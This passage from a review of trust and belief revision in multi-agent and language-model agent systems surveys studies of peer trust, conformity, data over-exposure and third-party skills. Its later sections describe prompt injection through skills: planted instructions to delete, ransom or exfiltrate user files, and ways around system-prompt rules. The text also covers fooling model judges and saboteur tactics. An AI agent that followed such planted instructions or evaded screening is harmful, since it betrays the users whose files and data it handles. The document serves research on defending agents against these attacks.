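The belief that room 2 is on fire depends on a percept of quality 3 and a plan of quality 1, so its quality is 1. If r1 also reports a fire there, the belief gains a second justification of quality 0, but the belief's quality stays at 1.

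To contract an item A, the agent takes three steps:

1. It deletes every justification that lists A as a support. Under reason maintenance, it also contracts any item that now has no justification. Under AGM, it leaves those items alone.
2. It goes through the justifications for A itself. If a justification has an empty list, the agent deletes it. Otherwise, the agent contracts the support with the lowest quality, so that it can't derive A in the same way again.
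3. It deletes A.

To revise its beliefs, the agent adds the new item and looks for two beliefs that contradict each other. It contracts the one with the lower quality, and repeats this until no contradictions remain. The new item may itself be contracted, so the agent may not end up believing it.

In the smoke example, r3's observation of room 2 has quality 3 and its earlier conclusion has quality 1. r3 contracts the conclusion, and with it the weakest support, which is the smoke plan. Under reason maintenance, this also removes the belief that room 1 is on fire, even though r3 has seen nothing to contradict it. If the programmer ranks built-in plans above perception, r3 instead deletes its belief that there is smoke in room 2, and keeps both the plan and the belief that room 1 is on fire. Neither result is good, because r3 discards a useful rule over one exception in the first case and rejects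 what the camera shows in the second. Jensen and Villadsen work through the same example with abstract symbols.

The number of steps in contraction grows at most in proportion to kr + n, where k is the largest number of supports in any justification, r is the number of justifications that have supports, and n is the number of simple statements in the belief base. With 1,000 statements and 200 such justifications of up to five supports each, kr + n is at most 2,000. Belief revision usually takes far more computation, because it is hard to check whether an arbitrary set of logical sentences is consistent. Alechina and colleagues avoid that check by allowing only simple statements and their negations, and by counting as conclusions only what the agent's plans can derive.

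### The treasure hunt

Jensen and Villadsen's main example is an agent, Ag1, that is looking for treasure. It has a built-in plan to dig wherever it believes the treasure is. Three other agents send it information:

| Time | What Ag1 adds | Quality | What Ag1 then removes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 | Ag2's report that the treasure is at a | 0 | |
| | the conclusion that it should dig at a | 0 | |
| 28 | Ag3's report that the treasure is not at a | 0 | Ag2's report and the conclusion |
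| 35 | its own percept that the treasure is at b | 3 | |
| | the conclusion that it should dig at b | 1 | |
| 45 | Ag3's report that the treasure is not at b | 0 | Ag3's new report |
| 49 | Ag4's plan: to get the treasure, climb a tree and don't dig | 0 | |
| 52 | the conclusions that it should climb at b and not dig there | 0 | both conclusions and Ag4's plan |

The reports about location a have the same quality, so Ag1 accepts Ag3's only because it is newer. At time 45, Ag1's sensors contradict Ag3, but Ag1 still keeps Ag3's earlier report about a. A person would probably reconsider that report too. Alechina and colleagues suggest basing the quality of a message on the sender's reliability, for which r3 could use its trust scores. Jensen and Villadsen give every sender a 0 and leave changing qualities to future work.

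At time 52, Ag1 believes both that it should dig at b and that it should not. The conclusion to dig rests on the percept and the built-in plan, so its quality is 1. The conclusion not to dig rests on the percept and Ag4's plan, so its quality is 0. Ag1 contracts the conclusion not to dig and its weakest support, Ag4's plan. Ag1 then has no justification for climbing the tree, so it drops that conclusion too. Under AGM, Ag1 would still believe it should climb the tree, even after deleting the plan that led to that belief.

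If the programmer had ranked communicated items at 1 and built-in plans at 0, the conclusion to dig would have the lower quality, and its weakest support would be the built-in plan. So Ag1 would delete the plan its programmer wrote and keep the one it received from a stranger.

### What revision can't repair

Listing the plan as a support helps when a belief came from a borrowed plan but looks like the agent's own. In the earlier stairwell example, r9's plan for getting upstairs made r3 believe that the stairwell was blocked. Suppose that plan only added the belief and left the climbing to another plan. In the original algorithm, a justification lists only the beliefs in the plan's trigger and context. This plan is triggered by a goal and its context is always true, so the list would be empty, as if r3 had added the belief independently. On seeing a clear stairwell, r3 would delete the belief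 but keep the plan, which would add the belief again the next time it ran. With Jensen and Villadsen's method, r3 would delete both.

By then r2 may have closed the stairwell, and changing r3's belief base won't reopen it. r3's report also remains in r2's belief base. Alechina and colleagues leave the programmer to handle intentions that depended on a deleted belief. Each deletion produces an event, so r3 could have a plan that responds by sending r2 an untell message, but r2 would still need a plan for reopening the stairwell.

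Revision also comes too late to prevent the first mistake. Adding a plan doesn't trigger a check, because the plan can't contradict anything until it runs. Ag1 found the fault in Ag4's plan quickly only because it used the plan immediately.

Jensen and Villadsen's method would miss the plan for leaving the hose at the door, because the method covers only plans whose bodies add beliefs or further plans, and the hose plan consists of physical actions. r3 could end up in a blocked corridor without its hose and still have no contradiction in its belief base. The programmer must also annotate the label of each plan that the method should cover. If r3 keeps the label that came with a borrowed plan, a saboteur can leave the annotation off.

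Even among beliefs, the method detects only a statement paired with its exact negation, so Ag1 could believe that the treasure is at a and also at b, or that someone is both dead and alive. Ag1 may also rederive a deleted belief from a plan it hasn't used yet.

### Deciding whether to believe a claim at all

With these methods, the agent accepts any claim that is consistent with its beliefs. Booth and Hunter (2018), in *Trust as a Precursor to Belief Revision*, ask why an agent should accept information from an untrusted source just because it is consistent with its beliefs. AGM requires the agent to accept every new claim, even one that contradicts its beliefs.

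Hansson, Fermé and colleagues (2001), in *Credibility Limited Revision*, drop that requirement. Let K be the agent's beliefs, α the new claim, C the set of claims the agent finds credible, and K ∗ α the result of ordinary AGM revision. The agent's new beliefs are

- K ∗ α, if α is in C
- K, otherwise

Booth, Fermé and colleagues (2012), in *Credibility-Limited Revision Operators in Propositional Logic*, give the example of two people describing their plans for the day. Agathe says she is having lunch with her father, and the listener believes her. When Bruno says he is having lunch with Queen Elizabeth II, the listener's beliefs don't change.

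One way to define C is to choose a set of core beliefs and reject whatever contradicts them. If one of r3's core beliefs is that r2 is in command, r3 rejects both an impostor's claim to command and a true report that r5 has taken over.

Later versions are less rigid. In *System of Spheres-based Two Level Credibility-limited Revisions* (2023), an agent that receives a moderately credible claim stops believing the opposite but does not accept the claim. If r3 received a doubtful report that a stairwell was blocked, it could stop assuming that the stairwell was clear. In *Interval Orders, Biorders and Credibility-limited Belief Revision*, Booth and Varzinczak (2026) allow an agent to accept a claim it would otherwise reject if it is given an explanation. Their example is the claim that a five-year-old nephew had lunch with King Charles. The listener rejects this at first, but may accept it on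 learning that the King visited a local school that day.

In credibility-limited revision, an agent decides whether to accept a claim based on the claim itself, regardless of who made it. In Booth and Hunter's trust-sensitive revision, the decision depends instead on what the sender is competent to judge. In their example, a doctor tells a patient that he has a throat infection and that the jewel in his necklace is not a diamond. The patient should believe the diagnosis and ignore the remark about the jewel.

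To define this, Booth and Hunter list every possible state of the world and sort the states into groups. Two states belong to the same group if the receiver doesn't trust the sender to tell them apart. When the sender makes a claim, the receiver

1. finds all the states in which the claim is true,
2. adds every other state in the same groups, and
3. revises its beliefs by the statement that the world is in one of these states.

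The patient's two groups are the states in which he is ill and those in which he is well. Each contains one state with a real diamond and one with a fake. If he starts out believing that he is well and that his diamond is real, the results are as follows:

| The doctor's claim | What the patient takes from it | What he then believes |
|---|---|---|
| you are ill | he is ill | ill, real diamond |
| the diamond is fake | nothing | well, real diamond |
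| you are ill and the diamond is fake | he is ill | ill, real diamond |

The approach in the last row lets an agent accept part of a claim, while the social-acceptance function and the basic form of credibility-limited revision accept or reject a claim as a whole. If r1 reports in one statement that the fire has turned east and that r5 is now in command, r3 can keep the part about the fire. *Selective Credibility-Limited Belief Update* (2026) also lets an agent accept part of a compound claim, depending on which parts could credibly come about.

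A sender can exploit this kind of trust by claiming more than it knows. Booth and Hunter describe a lamp that shines brightly with two good batteries, dimly with one, and not at all with none. You supply one battery, which you believe works, and an adversary supplies the other and tests the lamp in private. You trust the adversary to tell bright, dim and dark apart. If it says only that its own battery works, you shouldn't be convinced, because it may have seen a dim light and assumed that yours was dead. If it says that both batteries work, you infer that the light was bright and believe the claim. Booth and Hunter don't consider this a flaw, since trusting someone to make a distinction means accepting what follows from it. For r3, this means that a dishonest sender can sometimes get a rejected claim accepted by adding to it.

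Agents that report at the same time may disagree. Hunter and Booth's *Trust-Sensitive Belief Revision* replaces the groups of states with a measure of distance between states. This measure can express degrees of trust, so the most trusted reports prevail.

These approaches apply to statements, which are true or false. A plan that only adds beliefs can be written as a statement, such as "if there is smoke, there is fire", and could in principle go through the same tests. The hose plan can't, because an instruction to put down a hose is neither true nor false.

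### Withdrawing a statement from a language model

A language-model agent has no list of justifications unless a designer adds one. If another agent withdraws a statement, the withdrawal only adds text to the conversation, where the original statement and any conclusions drawn from it remain. *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?* (Park, Lim and Choi, 2026) tested how well ten open-weight models with 4 to 32 billion parameters handled such withdrawals. In the simplest task, the model had to choose the candidate with priority or, if nobody had priority, the one with the highest score. After the model answered, the researchers withdrew the priority and asked again.

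All the models chose correctly at first. When the withdrawal meant that a different candidate should win, they were right 93.1% of the time on average. When the same candidate should still win because of a higher score, they were right only 46.7% of the time. They often dropped the conclusion when one reason for it was withdrawn, even though another reason still supported it. Asking for brief reasoning before the answer raised the 46.7% to 74.5%. In a test of five of the models, telling them to review the remaining evidence added only 8.6 percentage points. Fine-tuning on one task improved answers considerably on that task but only modestly on others.

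These models are much smaller than the leading ones, so the percentages may not apply to larger models. But the errors do show a risk for agents that exchange messages. Someone who can't get a model to accept a false statement might still get it to abandon a true one by offering an extra reason to believe the true one and then retracting that reason.

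## Do language-model agents screen what other agents tell them?

Suppose a language model controls r3, and r9 sends it this message: "The stairwell is blocked. Go to the east side, and from now on open the vents before you enter a smoky room." In AgentSpeak, r9 would have to send three separate messages, a tell, an achieve and a tell-how, and r3's social-acceptance function (SocAcc) could accept the first and discard the other two. The language model gets all three as a single piece of text, and once it has read them, any part can affect what r3 does next.

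Labelling each sentence wouldn't fully solve the problem. "The commander wants the vents open" is a report, but a helpful agent may still open them. A procedure also stays in the model's context, so it can take effect many steps later, much as an installed plan does. Unless a designer adds a separate filter, the model does the only screening as it reads, and researchers have to test how well that works.

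### Recognising a reliable peer

In *Epistemic Context Learning*, Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can tell from past answers which of four peers to believe. Each model saw five earlier multiple-choice questions with the peers' answers, then had to name the most trustworthy peer. One peer was always right and the other three were always wrong. Guessing would have picked the right peer 25% of the time.

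| Model | MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | GPQA (graduate-level science) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 98–100% | 92.5% |
| GPT-5-mini | 99% | 90–92.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 93% | 85–90% |
| Qwen 3-4B | 97–99% | 50–52.5% |
| Qwen 3-8B | 82–87% | 40–42% |

The ranges cover two versions of the test, with and without the peers' reasoning on the current question. The test sets were small (90 questions from MMLU-Pro and 40 from GPQA), and the researchers had trained the two Qwen models on this task. Even so, both small models beat chance on the harder questions, but not by enough to be reliable.

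The correct answers weren't marked in the history, so each model had to work out which they were. A model could identify the reliable peer by recognising the right answer to just one of the five questions. The small models did much worse on GPQA, probably because they knew fewer of the answers. The counting formulas for trust have the same weakness, since r3 can't count r9's successes unless it can tell when r9 was right.

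A model may also be able to name the reliable peer without giving its answers more weight. In an earlier experiment, Zhou and colleagues trained two models with about 3 billion parameters to answer questions with the help of two peers, one always right and one always wrong. At test time, the peers swapped roles on the final question. A model that relied on the peers' records would have followed the formerly reliable peer and answered incorrectly. But when the models could read the peers' reasoning, the swap changed their accuracy by at most 5.4 percentage points, because they judged the arguments and mostly ignored the peers' records.

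The researchers' remedy has two steps. The model first writes a profile of the peers from the history alone. It then sees the profile and the current answers, but not the history. A persuasive answer therefore can't affect the model's opinion of the peer that gave it. With three deceptive peers out of four, this raised Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy on MMLU-Pro to 97.8%, from 84.4% when it saw the peers' answers without any history. When the peers were ordinary models of varying ability, none of them deceptive, the leading models gained little and sometimes did worse.

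Relying on records can make an agent less accurate when a trusted peer starts giving wrong answers. When Zhou and colleagues repeated the swap, Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy on the MMLU-Pro questions fell from 85.6% with no peers to 46.7% with the two-step method and a trusted peer that had suddenly turned wrong. GPT-5-mini fell only from 85.6% to 81.1%, perhaps because it was still checking the trusted peer's answers against its own knowledge. A saboteur that behaves well until the stakes are high could exploit Gemini's reliance on the record, just as it could exploit a trust score.

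### Deciding when to check

An agent that knows how reliable its partner is should be able to decide when checking is worthwhile. *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (Chu and Huang, 2026) tested seven models on 324 scenarios. In each one, the model makes three successive decisions about an imperfect partner, such as whether to rely on it, test it, help it or take over the work. The scenarios state all the costs and probabilities, so the best choice at each step can be calculated.

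GPT-5.6 Sol made all three choices correctly in 96.9% of the scenarios, and the other six models did so in 56.5% to 81.5%. Many of their mistakes came from buying tests they didn't need. In 32 scenarios the best first move was not to test anyone, but Claude Sonnet 5 paid for a test in 29 of them and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 26. In one of these scenarios, a test cost 0.30 and reduced later losses by only 0.046 on average. Together, all the models bought 108 of these unneeded tests, and 61 would have been useless even if they had been free, because they couldn't improve a later decision.

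The same models missed cheaper ways to learn. Suppose two advisers each propose a route. In the first round, reserving both routes costs 1.837 on average, while relying on one adviser costs 1.860. But if the agent reserves both, it learns only that at least one route worked. Relying on one adviser shows whether that adviser was right, which improves later choices and lowers the expected total cost from 9.282 to 8.681. In 15 scenarios of this kind, Sol always made the more informative choice, Sonnet 5 made it once, and Claude Haiku 4.5 never did. Yet in seven matching scenarios that offered the same kind of information through an explicit audit, Sonnet bought the audit every time.

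In 24 scenarios, Chu and Huang also gave the models the exact probabilities that a perfect reasoner would have inferred about the partner. This corrected six of Haiku's eight errors but caused five new ones. It corrected four of GPT-6 Luna's six errors and caused three new ones. So even a perfectly accurate trust score may not improve a model's decisions much if the model uses it poorly.

### Scores that agents don't use

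*Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues, 2026) found this problem in repeated negotiations. Five agents bargain over a project with five open issues, such as its budget and location. They take turns proposing a complete deal, and the first proposal to win four of the five votes becomes the agreement. If none does within 15 rounds, the game ends without a deal. One agent secretly wants no deal. The same agents play 20 games, and only their trust scores for one another carry over between games.

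To update these scores, the agents either counted good and bad acts for the beta formula to convert into a score, rated each other on five fixed measures, or chose their own criteria. The researchers focused on the models Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash. In their main setting, honest agents gave the saboteur the lowest score in at least 82.5% of assessments by the fifth game.

Some agents also received guidance on how to use the scores when proposing and voting. The agents chose their own criteria for trust. The table shows the percentage of games that ended in a deal in the study's other setting, where only one of the four honest agents was a hard bargainer.

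| What the agents received | Grok | Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| no trust scores | 45.5 | 36.5 |
| scores without guidance | 45.0 | 48.5 |
| scores with guidance | 68.5 | 52.5 |
| guidance, with every score fixed at 0.5 | 49.0 | 31.0 |
| guidance, with random scores | 55.5 | 33.5 |

Without guidance, scores made no difference to Grok, and Gemini's improvement was not statistically significant. Guidance without scores also did little. Grok needed both, but the scores it formed without guidance were already good enough. When the researchers gave guided agents the scores that unguided agents had formed, 61.5% of games ended in a deal. Gemini was better than Grok at spotting the saboteur when it chose its own criteria, but it benefited less from knowing who the saboteur was.

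Every game had a deal that all four honest agents could accept, and four votes were enough to pass it, so the saboteur could block such a deal only if an honest agent also voted no. The agents' written reasoning shows that some trusted the proposer but held out for a better offer. Others correctly distrusted the saboteur and predicted that it would vote no, but they concluded that the deal would fail and voted no themselves, which helped the saboteur block it.

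More deals aren't always better, though. GPT-5.4 Mini with reasoning turned off reached agreement in 99.5% of games, but in 67.8% of those deals at least one party accepted less than its own minimum. Sarker and colleagues focused on Grok and Gemini partly because those two didn't accept deals below their minimums.

### How trust forms, breaks and recovers

Chen (2026), in *Trust Between AI Agents*, measured trust by how much an agent pays to check its peers, whereas a score records what the agent says about them. In the game, four agents need a four-part password to escape from a room, and each knows only its own part. An agent can pay a coin to see another agent's puzzle and solve it independently, or it can volunteer a complete password. If the password is wrong, the volunteer dies. If nobody volunteers in a round, one agent dies at random. Three of the agents run the model under test,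 and the fourth follows a script that determines when it is right or wrong.

Some models check more than others by default, so Chen compared each model with a version of itself that had no memory of earlier games. The table shows checks per game.

| Model | No memory | Scripted agent always right | Scripted agent wrong in the first game only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.86 | 1.33 | 2.11 |
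| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.30 | 2.20 | 2.19 |
| GPT-5.1 | 2.80 | 0.42 | 1.18 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.64 | 0.63 | 2.76 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 1.94 | 1.15 | 2.32 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.16 | 5.69 | 5.17 |

The four larger models learned to stop checking a team that proved reliable. One early failure cancelled this effect completely for Gemini 3.1 Pro but not at all for Sonnet. The counts of checks include those on the other two copies of the model, so they measure trust in the whole team, not only in the scripted agent.

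Agents could also lose trust they had already formed. When the scripted agent was right for three games and then wrong for two, Opus made 2.51 checks per game instead of 1.33. Models also differed in which agents they checked after a failure. The share of GPT-5.1's checks directed at the scripted agent rose from 7% to 48% after one failure. Opus and Sonnet spread their checks among teammates about as before, so suspicion also fell on teammates who had never made a mistake.

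Recovery depended on when the failures happened. Sonnet aimed 57% of its checks at the scripted agent after two failures in a row, but only 24% after two failures four games apart, even though the second failure was more recent in that case. A beta score with a forgetting factor would do the opposite, because it penalises recent failures more. The models kept their memory as a written summary, and Chen suggests that two failures together look like a pattern in it, while separate ones look like accidents. A saboteur might therefore benefit from spacing out its betrayals.

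In this game, too little trust was the bigger danger. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the lowest score in every scenario, and 99% of its deaths came from rounds in which nobody volunteered. But Chen's rules penalize hesitation heavily, the scripted agent didn't time its actions to do the most harm, and each condition had only five to ten runs. The results are good evidence that constant checking can do harm, but only weak evidence of how much checking is safe when an opponent is trying to get a bad plan accepted.

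### Giving in to a wrong majority

In Solomon Asch's experiments of the 1950s, people went along with a unanimously wrong group in about 32% of the critical trials. Researchers now run versions of these experiments with language models. In *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026), each model answers a question after seeing seven peers give the same wrong answer. In *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (2026), models answer once alone and again after seeing the answers of six simulated peers, so researchers can count good and bad changes of mind separately.

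*Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* reviews earlier studies that found models are more likely to change their answers when the majority is larger, when they are less sure of their own answers, and when their peers seem more confident. Responding to the first two can be sensible, at least if the peers reached their answers independently. Responding to the third is a problem because the sender controls how confident a message sounds.

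Zhou and colleagues used their two-peer experiment to test what happens when both peers are wrong. A version of Qwen 2.5-3B that they trained to work alone answered 64.9% of a set of maths problems correctly. A version trained to consult peers answered only 5.4% correctly when both peers gave wrong answers without explanation, and 48.7% when it could read their faulty reasoning, presumably because it found some of the mistakes. These figures overstate how gullible an ordinary model would be, because one of the two peers had always been right in training, so choosing between them had always worked. But they show that training agents to cooperate with honest peers can teach them to rely on those peers instead of solving problems themselves. Having the model work out its own answer separately before it weighed the others helped, though accuracy stayed far below normal.

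Discussion can also lead a group to a wrong answer even when no agent lies. *Conformity Dynamics in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gives an example in which seven agents discuss whether spiders tend to approach people. At first, four of them correctly think this unlikely, with confidence of about 0.6. Over three rounds, the agents keep hearing the same plausible but weak explanation, and the group settles on the wrong answer. One agent goes from the right answer with a confidence of 0.63 to the wrong answer with a confidence of 0.80. It treats repetition as extra evidence, as r2 does when it counts r1's relayed report as a second witness.

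### Requests that an agent should refuse

Besides getting answers wrong, an agent might do something for a peer that it would refuse to do for a user. *Trust-Gated Capability Control* (2026) cites work in which attacks on the trust between agents raised the rate of harmful responses well above that of a single agent. This suggests that groups are easier to attack, but it doesn't isolate the effect of who is asking. To do that, researchers would have to send the same request to the same model, once from a user and once from a peer.

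The same paper treats as established that more trust between agents improves their success at tasks but also makes them reveal more than they should. This "trust-vulnerability paradox" comes from *The Trust Paradox in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Xu, Qi and colleagues, 2025). In the experiments, one agent holds sensitive information and another asks for help with a task. For example, a project manager needs the total cost of a team's salaries, and the other agent has everyone's individual salary and home address. A reply that contains more than the task requires counts as over-exposure.

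The researchers set the first agent's trust in the second to 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9, and ran 1,488 conversations across 19 scenarios. With the software framework they used most, these were the average rates of over-exposure:

| Model | Trust 0.1 | Trust 0.5 | Trust 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | 0.05 | 0.34 | 0.41 |
| DeepSeek | 0.12 | 0.42 | 0.50 |
| Qwen | 0.13 | 0.37 | 0.56 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.05 | 0.22 | 0.71 |

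On average, over-exposure clearly rises with the trust setting, though not in every scenario. But in this study the agent is assigned a level of trust instead of working it out from experience. The setting controls how strictly the agent refuses and how much detail it gives, and the agent reads in the scenarios that it trusts the other party very much or not at all. We would therefore expect it to say more at higher trust settings.

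The paper gives no evidence for the other half of the paradox, that trust improves task success. It defines no measure of success, and the success rates it reports for Llama-3-8B (0.05, 0.22 and 0.71) are the over-exposure rates from its table. It also cites the over-exposure chart as their source. The studies by Sarker and Chen offer better support for the idea that trust can help, but in those experiments the useful trust was based on a partner's record.

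Some of the disclosures may have been right. In one scenario, a gold warehouse is on fire, and an employee asks the manager for the password so he can help carry out the gold. A manager with good reason to trust the employee should probably give him the password and change it the next day, but the paper's strictest definition counts any disclosure of sensitive information as over-exposure.

Xu and colleagues also tried two defences. Splitting the sensitive information among several agents cut Llama's over-exposure at high trust from 0.71 to 0.38, but raised it at low trust from 0.05 to 0.15. The researchers attribute the rise to the extra messages. Adding a guardian agent to review replies lowered the high-trust figure to 0.36. Across the scenarios, urgent or unexpected requests led to more over-exposure (0.41) than open impersonation (0.20), so an agent that looks only for obvious malice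 will miss many requests it should refuse.

### Discussions weighted by trust

Some designers build the filter into the discussion. Gou and Liu (2026), in *Dynamic Trust-Aware Sparse Communication Topology for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Consensus*, describe DySCo, a system in which agents work on a question over several rounds and each agent hears from only a few others. DySCo ranks a sender higher if it is trusted, is confident, is relevant to the task, takes few resources to listen to, and disagrees with the receiver. Messages arrive with the sender's trust weight, and receivers are supposed to treat claims from senders with low weights as points to verify.

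After each round, DySCo updates the trust T in each agent:

T′ = λT + (1 − λ)(ρV + (1 − ρ)A)

V is a verifier's score for the agent's reasoning, and A is how much the agent agrees with the majority. λ controls the weight of the old trust, and ρ controls the weight of V relative to A.

Suppose six agents each start with a trust of 1/6, with illustrative settings of λ = 0.7 and ρ = 0.6. One agent is right but alone, so its verifier score V is 0.9 and its agreement score A is 0. Its new trust is 0.7 × 0.167 + 0.3 × (0.6 × 0.9), or about 0.28. The other five are wrong but agree with one another, so each has a V of 0.2 and an A of 1. Their new trust is 0.7 × 0.167 + 0.3 × (0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4), or about 0.27. The agent with the right answer is barely ahead, even though the verifier scored it far above the others. If the agents voted now with equal confidence, the wrong answer would win easily, because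 DySCo adds up the weights behind each answer. The dissenter's best chance is to persuade the others in the next round, and the bonus for disagreement makes them more likely to hear from it.

In tests with six copies of GPT-3.5 Turbo, a model several generations old, DySCo did slightly better than a discussion in which every agent hears all the others. On a set of school maths problems, it answered 84.3% correctly using 4,500 tokens per question, compared with 82.0% and 14,800 tokens for the full discussion. It gained 1.7 points on logic questions and 1.9 on common-sense questions. Accuracy on the maths problems fell to 81.5% without the trust weights and to 81.8% when senders were chosen by trust alone, so both the trust weights and the bonus for useful disagreement helped.

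When all agents heard one another, twelve did slightly worse than eight, while DySCo kept improving up to twelve agents. Gou and Liu attribute this to errors spreading more freely in fully connected groups. They tested only honest agents, so the results show that trust weights can save money and reduce noise, but not whether the weights would stop a saboteur. Gou and Liu also warn that an agent that happens to be right early on may gain lasting influence, and they suggest sometimes choosing senders at random.

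### When the judge is also a model

If a program can check a task's answer, as with a calculation or code with tests, it can supply V. Otherwise, DySCo uses another language model as the judge. Suppose the judge in the example above finds the majority's argument more convincing and reverses the scores, giving the dissenter 0.2 and the others 0.9. After one round, trust in the dissenter is 0.15 and trust in each of the others is 0.40. The system now discounts the only correct answer, and because trust carries over between rounds, a better score in the next round would only partly restore trust in the dissenter.

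Earlier work cited in *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* found that majority votes and source labels can shift a model's verdict. Chu and Huang cite a study in which both people and model judges trusted the same text more when it was labeled as human-written. If the majority influences the judge, V and A are no longer separate evidence, so the formula counts the majority's opinion twice. Raising ρ to give the judge more weight won't help.

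The judge has to read the messages it is judging, so a sender can write them to influence the judge as well as the receiver. Nothing in DySCo screens what reaches the judge. Using a second model to judge the first wouldn't solve this, because a sender could try to influence the second model too.

Other designs put limits on the judge. Zhou's two-step method hides the current message while the model forms its opinion of the sender, so the message can't affect that opinion. In the negotiation study, models that used the beta formula only reported evidence, and the formula turned it into scores. In the study's main setting, this was the only one of the three methods that ranked the saboteur last in more than 89% of assessments in every condition. When Grok chose its own criteria without guidance, it ranked the saboteur last in 75%. The model still decided what counted as a good or bad act, so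 a saboteur who could disguise its acts would also score well under the formula.

*Trust-Gated Capability Control* addresses a different weakness, where a high score in one respect can hide a low one in another. It combines several components of trust using a generalised mean, with a parameter p that sets how much the lowest score matters. At p = 1 the result is an ordinary average, so a sender with scores of 0.95 and 0.4 gets 0.675. As p falls towards minus infinity, the result approaches 0.4. The combined score then limits what the agent may do. If a judge wrongly raises one score, this rule limits the harm as long as another score stays low, but a judge that wrongly lowers one can shut out an honest agent.

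## What happens when language-model agents install skills written by strangers?

A skill stays on an agent's disk for later sessions, whereas a message from another agent drops out of the language model's context when the session ends. This makes a skill the closest thing a language-model agent has to a plan acquired by tell-how. Anthropic introduced the format for its Claude models in October 2025 and, according to its *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025), made it an open standard that December. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports a count of about two million public skills by the end of April 2026, though a skill listed in several places could count more than once.

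### What a skill contains

A skill is a folder with one required file, SKILL.md. The file begins with a name and a description of what the skill is for, and the rest is instructions in ordinary prose. The folder can also hold scripts, templates and reference documents.

*An Empirical Study of Downstream Adaptation for Agent Skills* (2026) describes how an agent loads these parts in stages. The agent first reads only the name and description of each installed skill. When a task seems to match a description, it opens that skill's file and reads the instructions, then turns to the scripts and other files if the instructions call for them.

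Suppose r3 runs on a language model and installs a skill from r9's brigade. The description says "Use when ordered to take up a post", and the instructions say to leave the hose at the door, move to the post and start spraying. The parts correspond roughly to those of a classical plan:

| AgentSpeak | Skill | What differs |
|---|---|---|
| trigger | description | the interpreter matches symbols, while the model judges whether the task fits |
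| context | no required counterpart | the author may state conditions, but only the model's reading enforces them |
| body | instructions and scripts | the model interprets the prose, and a script is a program in its own right |
| plan library | skills folder | the model sees every description from the start |

The last two differences matter most for security. An AgentSpeak plan can use only the actions the agent's programmer provided, and a reader can list them. A skill's script can do anything the user's account allows, unless someone restricts it.

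An AgentSpeak plan also does nothing until its trigger occurs. But a skill's description goes into the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model reads before the user's request, so text hidden there can influence the model even if it never opens the skill. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) warns reviewers against studying a skill's instructions and only skimming its description, because the description is more consequential.

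### How much a good skill helps

The best evidence for installing skills comes from SkillsBench. Li and colleagues gave agents 87 practical tasks, with and without skills that people had written for that kind of work, and graded the results with automatic tests. They used 18 combinations of a model and a harness, the software that connects the model to files and tools. Skills raised the average pass rate from 33.9% to 50.5%, and every combination improved, by 4.1 to 25.7 percentage points. The gain was largest in natural science (28.8 points) and smallest in mathematics and operations research (9.7).

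A randomly downloaded skill would probably help less, because reviewers had vetted these skills and rejected tasks on which the skills made no measurable difference.

Even these skills lowered the pass rate on 13 of the 87 tasks, by up to 7.4 points. Some prescribed a heavier procedure than the task needed, and others displaced a better method that the agent would have used by default. Like the plan for leaving the hose at the door, both kinds described one correct procedure without saying when to avoid it.

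Agents could avoid strangers' skills by writing their own, but in the three combinations that the researchers tested, agents with self-written skills scored 8.1 to 11.5 points lower than agents with none. This was partly because some agents never found the skills they had written, and partly because some skills contained confidently stated errors.

### Do agents follow harmful instructions in a skill?

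In *Skill-Inject*, Schmotz, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues (2026) added harmful instructions to otherwise ordinary skills and gave agents routine tasks that used those skills. Some were instructions no agent should ever follow, such as deleting the user's files or encrypting them for ransom. The table shows how often agents carried these out. The second column comes from a smaller set of 36 instructions, each of which the researchers tried at five places in the file.

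| Model | Single attempt | At least one of five places |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini | 68.3% | 75.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 62.2% | 72.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 46.3% | 66.7% |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 42.7% | 61.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 42.7% | 63.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 18.3% | 38.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.9% | 19.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8.5% | 8.3% |

Stronger models weren't reliably safer. Haiku, the smallest of the three Claude models, was the safest of all, while the mid-sized Sonnet followed nearly half the instructions.

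Other instructions were harmful only in some settings. For example, a skill for making presentations told the agent to upload a backup of every file to "our central server". The upload is good practice if the user's employer owns the server, but theft if the skill's author does. Without guidance, agents followed between 41% (Haiku) and 79% (Gemini 3 Flash) of these instructions.

Warnings helped, but an attacker could undo most of the benefit. Across three models, a rule in the system prompt forbidding the action cut the average rate from 46.8% to 26.1%. With the same rule in place, the rate was 43.7% when the attacker could also add a sentence to the skill's description. Hiding the harmful step in a script worked too, often because the agent ran the script without reading it.

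Schmotz and colleagues also used language models to screen the skills before installation. The models approved 88 to 99% of the clean skills and rejected most of the altered ones. But many models still rejected the backup instruction and others like it when given a policy that authorised the action. A screener can judge such a skill correctly only if it has the user's rules and applies them.

These models were among the leading ones at the start of 2026, and the rates for current models may be lower. A later test, *Can Agents Trust Their Skills?* (2026), first identified places where agents let text from a skill reach sensitive operations. The researchers then installed 633 real skills on several agents, and 25.1% of the 2,963 runs passed through one of those weak points. This shows that ordinary skills already use the routes an attacker would need, not that a quarter of the skills were malicious.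 With small edits, the researchers turned 15 of the skills into complete attacks.

### How many public skills are harmful?

How dangerous these skills appear depends mostly on what an auditor counts. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 31,132 skills and found at least one vulnerability in 26.1%, including careless habits such as failing to fix the version of a software dependency. Only 5.2% of the skills had a pattern that strongly suggested malice. On a hand-labelled sample, 86.7% of the alerts from the study's detection tool were correct, and the tool found 82.5% of the vulnerable skills.

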